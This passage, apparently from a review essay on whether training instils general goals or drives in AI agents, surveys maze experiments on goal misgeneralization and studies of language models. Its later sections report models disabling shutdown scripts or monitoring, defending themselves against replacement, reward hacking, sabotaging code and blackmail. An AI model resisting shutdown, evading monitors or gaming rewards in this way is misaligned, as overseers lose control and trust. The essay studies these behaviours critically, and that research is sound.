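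However, an AI could meet conditions that favour a general drive for resources more often than animals did. The problems that animals faced had few physical resources in common, whereas many tasks for an AI agent require money, computing power or access permissions. Much of the wider debate about evolution, such as how quickly human abilities grew or how far modern people still share their ancestors' values, has little bearing on whether training gives an AI general skills or general goals.

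### Searching for a good reward function

Singh and colleagues tested part of the evolutionary argument in simulation. They wanted to know which rewards would produce the fittest animals if each animal had to learn how to behave during its own life. They write the search as:

best reward function = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from r, and F is the fitness of that life. The average is over many environments. The obvious choice for r is fitness itself, which in their experiments meant rewarding the agent only for eating.

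The first experiment used a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life. There were six possible arrangements. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat immediately or lose the food. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

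Each agent started life knowing nothing about its surroundings and learned by updating value estimates. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained no food for the first half. The table shows the best reward function they found for each version.

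| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

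Both reward functions favour opening boxes as well as eating. In the second version, the reward for a half-open box is negative but 0.04 higher than for the other hungry states, which is enough to attract the agent. During the first half of its life, the agent ran back and forth opening empty boxes. When food appeared, it had already learned where to go. In both versions, agents rewarded only for eating got less food over their lives. They tended to stay beside one box and wait for it to close.

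Opening boxes is a means to food in all six environments, but here the agent treated it as an end. For those first 10,000 steps, it had what amounts to a standing drive for open boxes, even though they did nothing for its fitness. The drive was also limited in strength. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't take enough time to eat. This is a milder form of the failure that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which an agent stays at the means instead of going on to the end.

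Under the best reward function, the agent still had to learn where the boxes were, since this changed from one environment to another. Singh and colleagues conclude that a search over rewards captures what environments share, while learning captures what is particular to each. This result fits the first view well, but the experimenters had partly built that division into the setup. The reward functions they searched could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open, but not on the agent's location. They also chose how quickly boxes closed so that the agent would usually benefit from running between them.

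A second experiment produced something like curiosity. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that was visible only once the bird reached it. After the bird ate, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird planned using a model that wrongly assumed the bird could see everything relevant. Singh and colleagues let the reward combine eating with a bonus for actions that the bird hadn't tried recently in the same place.

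| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that cared only about worms usually got stuck, because its model predicted food in places where it had found food before. The novelty bonus kept it moving. The bonus made up for the bird's poor understanding of its world, which Singh and colleagues regard as a major function of such rewards. They cite an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent with a full understanding of cause and effect would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Rewarding intermediate steps such as eating helps only an agent without that understanding.

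An AI that plans well should therefore have less need for built-in desires for useful things. That favours the third view, at least when the reward function is tuned to a capable learner. The argument is less reassuring if the AI forms these desires while it is still weak and nothing later removes them.

### Training a reward function and training a policy

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one works only for small problems. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* extended the idea with gradients. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) uses a neural network with memory as the reward function, so that a reward can depend on the agent's whole life so far, including which states it has already visited. Each agent begins with a randomly initialised policy and faces a task drawn from a range of tasks, some of which may change during its life. There are two kinds of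 update:

change in the policy = α × gradient of the learned reward

change in the learned reward = β × gradient of the lifetime return

The lifetime return is the total reward for the designer's actual task over the agent's whole life, and α and β set the step sizes. In the second calculation, the program can calculate which change to the learned reward would have led the agent to learn better behaviour, because a small change to that reward causes a small, predictable change in how the policy updates.

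Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the first kind of update, with a reward that the developer supplies. The difference matters because Singh and colleagues' search could store information only in a reward function, which affects behaviour only by setting what a learner seeks. If the search adds points for open boxes, the learner treats open boxes as an end, regardless of why the points were added. Because the search could store only ends, it can't show that a process able to store knowledge, plans or habits would store ends too.

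Ordinary training also differs from evolution in that the same network continues from one task to the next. It can store "fetch tools when they will help" directly, so it doesn't need a desire for tools to help it rediscover their uses. If the developer instead replaced the agent after every hundred workshop tasks with a new one that knew nothing, a bonus for picking up tools would help each new agent discover early that they are worth having.

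A reward function and a policy also carry over differently to new conditions. If someone swapped the controls for left and right, an agent with a reward for opening boxes could learn the new controls and go back to opening boxes, because its aim would be unchanged. An agent with only a fixed policy would keep its old responses and turn the wrong way. A policy that could work out the new controls would be harder to classify, because its ability to adapt could come from an aim stored in the network or from one in its instructions.

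Training is more like evolution when the network it shapes can also learn during a task, as language models can when they use the results of earlier attempts in the same conversation. Training could give such a network something like curiosity if exploring early usually improved its final score. But it could also teach the network to explore only when it lacks information.

Developers can also reproduce the evolutionary process by hand, by trying several reward functions and keeping the one that produces the most capable agent. Singh and colleagues ran a similar search over rewards. Developers might keep a bonus for collecting tools because it speeds up early learning. If they leave it in place, the agent has a reason to collect tools on every later task, even when the tools are useless.

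## Experiments with small trained agents

Researchers can retrain small agents in simulated mazes with different rewards, which they can't do with the evolution of squirrels. They also know every task and every reward in the agents' training. The experiment most like the workshop example is "keys and chests", a key-collecting task that Langosco and colleagues included in the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

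In one experiment, an agent moved through randomly generated mazes and saw only the picture on the screen, which showed its unused keys in one corner. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys couldn't open anything. This lowered its discounted reward. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in several training runs, though they don't report in the main text how often it happened.

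Most of their other agents pursued something that only happened to coincide with the reward. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. A key, however, is a means to the reward, because the agent can't open a chest without one. The keys-and-chests experiment is therefore the clearest case described here of an agent pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful.

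In the earlier model, always collecting beats checking when (1 − q)c < k, where q is the share of cases in which the means is useful. Every key in training could open a chest, so q was 1 and the left side was zero. Always collecting was therefore the better rule, however little effort checking took. The experiment shows that an agent trained without surplus keys can learn to collect without limit, but not what it would have learned if there had sometimes been a surplus.

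### A habit, a drive or poor chest-finding

A habit explains the result about as well as a drive. The network had no memory and chose each move from the current picture. It found its way to keys from wherever it was in new mazes, so it wasn't repeating a fixed route. But the keys looked just as they had in training, and training had given it no reason to stop walking towards them.

Occasionally the agent noticed the keys in its own inventory display and spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened. This slightly favours the habit explanation, because an agent that wanted to have keys and understood that it already had these would not do this. However, an agent that wanted keys might do the same if it mistook the display for more keys.

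The agent may also have been bad at looking for chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its strategy as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That works well when chests are everywhere, because an agent looking for keys will keep coming across chests. The agent may therefore have had little practice at seeking out distant chests, and some of what looks like an attachment to keys could be a weak interest in chests.

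An agent's estimates of future reward don't establish what it is pursuing either. In the CoinRun agent, the critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there and kept moving right, away from where the critic's estimates were highest. Similarly, an agent's critic could overvalue axes even if the agent didn't seek them out.

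### How many counterexamples training needs

If the problem is that training mazes never have surplus keys, a developer could add some that do. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied smaller shares of what they call "distinguishing" levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In these levels, an agent that pursues the substitute goal can do noticeably worse at the true one. In their version of keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They also built two mazes in which a mouse had to find cheese. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and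 with only distinguishing levels.

| Environment | What usually went together in training | Distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese and the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares of counterexamples in training, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but tended to pursue the corner, the dish or the keys when doing so conflicted with the intended goal.

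Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use a proof to explain why this can happen. Suppose the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that fails completely on those levels but is perfect on the rest loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop with that agent. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

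In keys and chests, hoarding keys also reduced the agent's reward only slightly. The training method lowered a reward's value by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a 20-step detour before opening a chest lowered the reward for that chest by only about 2%. The agent lost much more only if it ran out of time, after 128 steps. But the small penalty can't fully explain the 10% threshold, because the cheese in the corner required about as many counterexamples, and an agent that stayed in the corner there lost the entire reward.

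Researchers can also find useful counterexamples and repeat them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by measuring regret, which is how far an agent's result falls short of the best possible result on the same level. One program stored levels and trained the agent mostly on those with the highest regret. A more flexible program also edited stored levels to create similar ones. If the agent hoards keys, a program like this should give it more levels on which hoarding is a mistake. In theory, an agent that minimises its worst possible regret can't misgeneralise badly on any level the program can choose.

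In practice, the result depended on how well the editing program could measure regret. When the experimenters gave the program the exact best score for every level, it largely prevented misgeneralisation in all three environments, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was distinguishing. When the program had to estimate the best score from the agent's own best attempt, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training. Levels with surplus keys contain few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score there by luck, and the program had little evidence that the agent could have done better. Chen and colleagues disabled tools on some attempts to get around a similar problem.

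Training that stops the hoarding doesn't necessarily teach the agent to work out how many keys it needs. Agents that trained only on levels with surplus keys did not do well on levels where keys were scarce. If they had learned a general conditional strategy, they should have done well on both. An agent that trains on a mixture of levels could learn one rule for mazes with many chests and another for mazes with many keys, and neither rule would necessarily suit a maze with, say, six of each.

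### Redirecting a trained navigator

Researchers can also look for a goal inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

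Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy, using three measures of distance. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the length of the actual path, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activated the agent's pursuit of it. This fits shard theory, since the agent had more than one motive and its surroundings affected which one it acted on.

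About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, the numbers were high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their contents with numbers recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

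They then raised a single number in one of the channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. Without further training, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The rest of the network could already find a way there. This is good evidence for part of the third view, that the same skill can be used to reach different targets.

But the experiment may have changed the network's perception rather than its goal. Editing the number could have made the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. In a related test, Mini and colleagues subtracted the pattern of activity that the cheese produced, and this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

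The edits also gave only partial control over the agent. It was harder to steer to places far from its usual path towards the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Adding a pattern associated with the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting the same pattern did not make it less likely. So even if developers can send an agent somewhere new by editing its internal signals, they can't assume that a similar edit will remove an unwanted attraction.

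### Goals learned one after another

The cheese-seeking network was trained on only one goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked what remains of an agent's first goal after it trains on a second.

Brown and Young placed agents in small, randomly generated mazes and rewarded them for reaching an object, such as a red cross. The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. In the main analysis, they trained 12 agents on one object each. They then made 96 copies of these agents and trained each copy on a second object, which was always red or black. This gave 108 agents in total. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

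The test mazes contained two objects instead of one. One extra colour and two extra shapes brought the total to 24 different objects and 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither before time ran out.

Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, with a larger gap between two scores meaning a more reliable preference. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used those scores to predict the agents' preferences in the rest. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. This figure comes from a larger set of almost 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless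 object in the maze.

Agents usually kept the preferences they learned in the first stage of training through the second. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, came to value crosses but also had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, which had brought it no reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents trained on a wider range of features also pursued more of the objects in the tests.

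### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value depends on the numbers for its features. The model simulates training by raising the numbers that belong to the current goal until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, leaving the others unchanged.

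Consider a simplified version in which every feature starts with a value of 0, all features are equally easy to learn, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.4.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
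| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the values of blue and diamond persist because nothing in the later stage lowers them. In the third row, red already has a value of 0.7 when the second stage begins. The red cross needs only another 0.7, which training divides equally between red and cross. Red's value rises further, and cross ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had, because the agent already approaches red things and training has less left to correct.

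In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. In Brown and Young's mazes, shapes mattered more than colours. The cross was the easiest feature to learn and black the hardest, perhaps because the walls were black too. Colour mattered more when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. So knowing that two features both accompany the reward isn't enough to predict which one an agent will pursue.

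The full model used only an agent's training history to predict which of two objects the agent would prefer. It was right in 79 to 88% of clear cases, depending on how the calculation treated attempts in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 72 to 77%. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well. However, they ran each training sequence only once and used one kind of network and one training method.

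### Shared targets and shared means

The agents kept values from the first stage of training, which makes it more plausible that an agent could keep a drive after it stops earning reward. But the second stage of these experiments rarely penalized the old preferences. An agent looking for a red cross in a maze with no blue diamonds earns the same reward whether or not it still prefers blue diamonds. If approaching them had reduced its reward, the preference might have faded.

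The agents' preferences were also for things they had been rewarded for reaching. Brown and Young's mazes contained nothing like a key, which is useful only for getting something else. Their results show how a preference for a target spreads to similar objects, but not whether an agent comes to value the means of reaching a target. They also don't distinguish a drive from a habit, since an agent that always walks towards red things out of habit would get the same scores.

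The agents also trained on one goal at a time, whereas the dispute is mainly about training on many tasks together. The simplified model suggests what mixing the tasks might do. If an agent trains equally on red crosses and red diamonds, every update raises the value of red, but only half of the updates raise the value of each shape. Red ends up worth about 0.93, and each shape about 0.47. With a hundred different red shapes, red would be worth about 1.39 and each shape only about 0.01. The shared feature would then account for nearly all of the agent's preferences, much as Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb would predict.

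That is a calculation from a simplified model, not an experimental result. Brown and Young fit a version of their model that ignores the order of the stages, and it predicted agents' preferences almost as well as the full model, but those agents had still trained on one goal at a time. The calculation also assumes that every red object earns a reward, but keys earn nothing. How much value keys would accumulate depends on how the agent learns to connect them with chests.

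None of these four studies varies the number of tasks an agent trains on at once and then measures how strongly it pursues a means that all the tasks share. Keys and chests includes such a means, but it has only one kind of task. Brown and Young's mazes have several goals, with no shared means of reaching them.

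## Evidence from language models

Unlike those small agents, a large language model trains on many kinds of task. If such training tends to produce general goals, signs of them might become more common as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training.

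They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 of these copies, or checkpoints. The first had finished supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second had also finished preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The other 14 came from the RLVR stage, in which programs check most of the answers. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, such as a plan to avoid shutdown or deceive people. A response counted as showing instrumental reasoning if it scored at least 0.5.

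| Checkpoint | Responses with instrumental reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| End of RLVR | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before RLVR began. The peak at step 200 is also a single checkpoint, and the checkpoints on either side of it have counts of 26 and 29, so RLVR may never have raised the share above its level after preference training.

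The later fall is clearer. Between the first checkpoint and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started to. Alparslan and colleagues ran two tests of whether chance could explain the drop in scores. Their abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, but the body of the paper gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same tests. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the share fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.029. These tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only a fall. A two-sided t-test for the larger model would give a p-value of about 0.07.

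### Problems with the measurement

Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same responses. The two judges agreed on an average of 68.75% of them, ranging from 55% at step 200 to 88% at the end. The researchers call this moderate agreement and suggest that the final responses are easier to classify.

The published figures suggest a less reassuring explanation, which is that Gemini may have found almost no instrumental reasoning at any stage. At ten of the 16 checkpoints, the judges' rate of agreement equals the share of responses in which GPT-4o found no instrumental reasoning. At the other six, it is within four percentage points of that share. The average gap between the judges' scores also matches GPT-4o's average score at the first and last checkpoints, as it would if Gemini had given only zeros. Either Gemini applied a much stricter standard or something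 went wrong with its scoring. In both cases, the rise and fall probably appear only in GPT-4o's ratings.

Another concern is that responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but this model reasons at length before it answers. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), its responses during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Those responses were mostly to hard problems, and the 76 prompts may need less thought. Even so, the limit probably cut off many responses before the model reached its answer, so GPT-4o may often have judged only the start of the model's reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues don't report how many responses were cut off.

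The 1,024-token limit could have produced some of the fall. The developers found that responses became slightly shorter early in reinforcement learning and then slowly longer, so a later checkpoint might reach the limit while still going over the situation, before it arrives at a plan. But supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to reason at length, so the limit would have affected the first checkpoint too. A slow increase in length seems unlikely to explain a fall of more than half. Running the first and last checkpoints again with a much higher limit would show how much the limit matters.

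If the fall is real, its cause is still unclear. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks maths or code gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, and that RLVR may narrow the range of things the model tends to write. They also point to methods that limit how far training can move a model from an earlier version of itself, but the developers removed that limit from the reinforcement learning stage. About a fifth of the prompts in that stage were general chat, and another language model scored the answers to those. If it gave sinister plans low scores, training could have discouraged them directly.

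The result is also a weak test of the view that shared training instils shared goals. Ngo and colleagues expect a model to develop a drive for resources when resources consistently help it earn reward, but having more money doesn't help a model solve an equation. A fall in instrumental reasoning counts against the idea that any broad training produces such drives, but it doesn't show what would happen if most of the tasks involved budgets, accounts and access permissions.

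### What a written plan can show

The 76 prompts come from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. It is told that the conference's success is its ultimate goal, and is asked for its plans, including any steps people might not notice, and whether it would consider subtle approaches. In another, the model manages a project that is running late, for a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model.

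A model that proposes keeping the sceptics away on some pretext needn't have any drive. The prompt supplies the goal, describes the obstacle and invites the deception. A model could write the same plan because it follows instructions well, or because it continues the story as the opening suggests. At most, the plan shows that the model can work out what would help with a given goal, which is all a conditional strategy requires. Evidence of a standing drive would have to come from tasks that give no reason for the behaviour.

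Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompts explained their results. They labeled prompts that were harmful in tone (41 of the 76), served a social good, or presented people as obstacles. Together, the three labels explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. So the tone doesn't account for the rise and fall, but this doesn't make the responses better evidence of motive.

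A low score is hard to interpret too. A model may stop writing about how to appear aligned because it no longer reasons that way, or because training has made it less likely to put such reasoning into words. Alparslan and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Tests in which a model acts are more informative. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several, including one by the research group Palisade. Palisade had models work through a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. So in most of the first 100 runs, o3 may simply have put its task ahead of a shutdown it hadn't been told to accept. This explanation fits Grok 4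 less well, because it still interfered about 90% of the time after Palisade strengthened the instructions.

Chin also describes tests in which OpenAI's o1 was given a strongly worded goal and discovered that its developers planned to replace it. In about 5% of these tests, it tried to disable the system monitoring it. Without the strong wording, it did so in less than 1%. Behaviour that depends so much on the assigned goal looks more like a strategy for achieving that goal than a separate drive, though the model occasionally did this without the strong wording.

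### One model in two roles

Researchers learn little by asking a model whether it wants to survive, because training often teaches models to say no. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, instead gave models the same decision twice. In one version, the model is the system in use and must decide whether to accept a replacement that does slightly better on standard tests. In the other, it is the proposed replacement. If the model's decision depended only on the test scores, it would be the same both times.

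The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model defends the old system when it plays the old one and the new system when it plays the new one. Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. The lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. The rates weren't clearly related to the models' scores on a hard science test.

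The bias was strongest when the replacement was better by less than two percentage points. Models playing the old system often brought up switching costs that were not in the scenario, then dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement. Migliarini and colleagues also had models choose as an outside adviser, and the adviser often preferred to keep the old system too when the improvement was very small. Overall, though, the replacement's choices agreed well with the adviser's, while in the most biased models the old system's choices did not.

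The answers can reasonably be described as self-preservation, but the "self" is whichever system the prompt assigns. If a model had a drive to keep itself in use, changing the label shouldn't be enough to change which system it defends. The tendency to argue for the assigned side stayed the same, which is close to what the third view would predict from a skill that serves any goal. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need a comparison in which the model takes a side but its survival isn't at stake, such as recommending one of two printers.

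Other results fit this reading only partly. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B defended its role in 76.6% of scenarios, and it still did so in 32.1% when told that it should accept replacement. The bias also persisted when the old system was a known security risk. Reasoning usually reduced the bias. For one OpenAI model, the rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. But some of that improvement may depend on recognising a test, since the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33.2% to 19.7% when the prompt said the scenario was an evaluation.

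A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to almost every replacement, even by some models that scored lower than it did. GPT-5.1 was more willing to be replaced by GPT-5.2 than by models from other companies. That preference could come from what the model had read about product families, or the developer could have trained it deliberately.

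### How a narrow lesson spreads

Experiments on emergent misalignment give better evidence that training a model on one task can change its behaviour on many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned responses 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

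The comparison with the security course suggests that the model responded to what the examples implied about their author. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training shifts the model towards such characters. The behaviour that spread was not a skill at writing bad code, and it doesn't look like a useful means of writing it either, since praising dictators does nothing to make code insecure.

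Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they compared internal activity before and after this kind of training and found several patterns that correspond to misaligned characters. One of these, which they call a toxic persona, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. They also found that misalignment could spread after reinforcement learning, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

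Nadaf looked for such a pattern before any harmful training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the difference in the model's activity. The differences for four unrelated topics overlapped far more than they would by chance. When he blocked this shared pattern during training on bad data, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of responses to zero. Adding the pattern to a model with no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its responses misaligned.

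Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it. Shared updates would produce this pattern, since each subject requires its own knowledge but all four reinforce the same character. However, the finding comes from one fairly small model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's fine-tuning on code also did not reproduce the difference that Betley and colleagues found. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

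A change of character explains most of this better than a new goal does. An agent with a goal tends to act to bring about some outcome, and it is hard to think of an outcome that insecure code, dictators and petty crime all serve. But the character needn't be consistent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A single villainous character doesn't easily account for the second group, unless it also lies about being aligned.

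Similar effects can follow from more ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. The model learned reward hacking, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

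The harmful behaviour here looks more like the pursuit of a goal, because sabotage takes several steps. But when the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the broader misbehaviour disappeared, although the model still learned to cheat. If rewarding cheating were enough to create a general drive, the wording of the prompts shouldn't have mattered so much. The result makes more sense if the model had been learning what sort of character cheats when cheating is forbidden.

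None of these experiments rewarded a model for pursuing something generally useful, such as resources. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) came closer in *Alignment Tampering* by linking unwanted traits to good answers. In their main experiment, they trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It didn't favor the word itself, but its rankings didn't record why one answer was better than another. After preference training, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

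Hahm and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three instrumental goals, including self-preservation and requests for resources. When they used the learned reward to pick the best of several responses, all three goals appeared more often in the ones selected. This supports the rule of thumb that whatever consistently accompanies reward tends to increase. But the experimenters had built in the link between these goals and response quality, and picking a response doesn't change the model that wrote it. This part of the experiment therefore shows how reward could favor instrumental goals, but not that a model would acquire a lasting drive to pursue them.

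Something similar could explain why instrumental reasoning rose during OLMo's preference training, though nobody has tested this. The developers paired answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one and trained OLMo to favour the strong model's answers. If the strong model also wrote elaborate strategic plans more often, OLMo would have learned to write more of them.

### Motives that came with the text

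A language model is trained on text by people who want money, fear death and compete for power, and on stories about machines that refuse to shut down. If it later shows a motive that would help with many tasks, the motive may have come from this text rather than from training on the tasks. The small agents in mazes were not trained on such text, so their results are easier to interpret.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced some of the patterns behind emergent misalignment to pretraining text. They searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for those that best matched the patterns, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Training a model further on those documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but training it on artificial questions and answers with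 the same content did. A model may learn what villains are like from stories, then come to act like one when it is trained to answer as a villain would.

Training on stories can also reduce a motive. Chin reports that Anthropic lowered the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on examples of safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AI. Because the training combined the two, the result doesn't show the effect of the fiction alone. Still, if new text can reduce blackmail this much, earlier training text may well have contributed to it.

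The same problem affects the OLMo results. The model already showed instrumental reasoning in a quarter of its responses before its own reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning had already influenced it indirectly, because many of the example answers it had learned to imitate came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which other companies had trained with reinforcement learning. Comparing the first and last checkpoints can therefore show what OLMo's later training added or removed, but not where the instrumental reasoning came from.

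For a developer, a drive learned from novels may be just as dangerous as one learned from rewards. It also suggests an easier way the first view could be true. If pretraining had already supplied a character who wanted resources, training on many tasks would only have to reward that character more often than others, rather than build the drive from nothing. Nadaf's experiment with four subjects shows how varied training might do this, though its data was deliberately bad.

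### Agents on longer tasks

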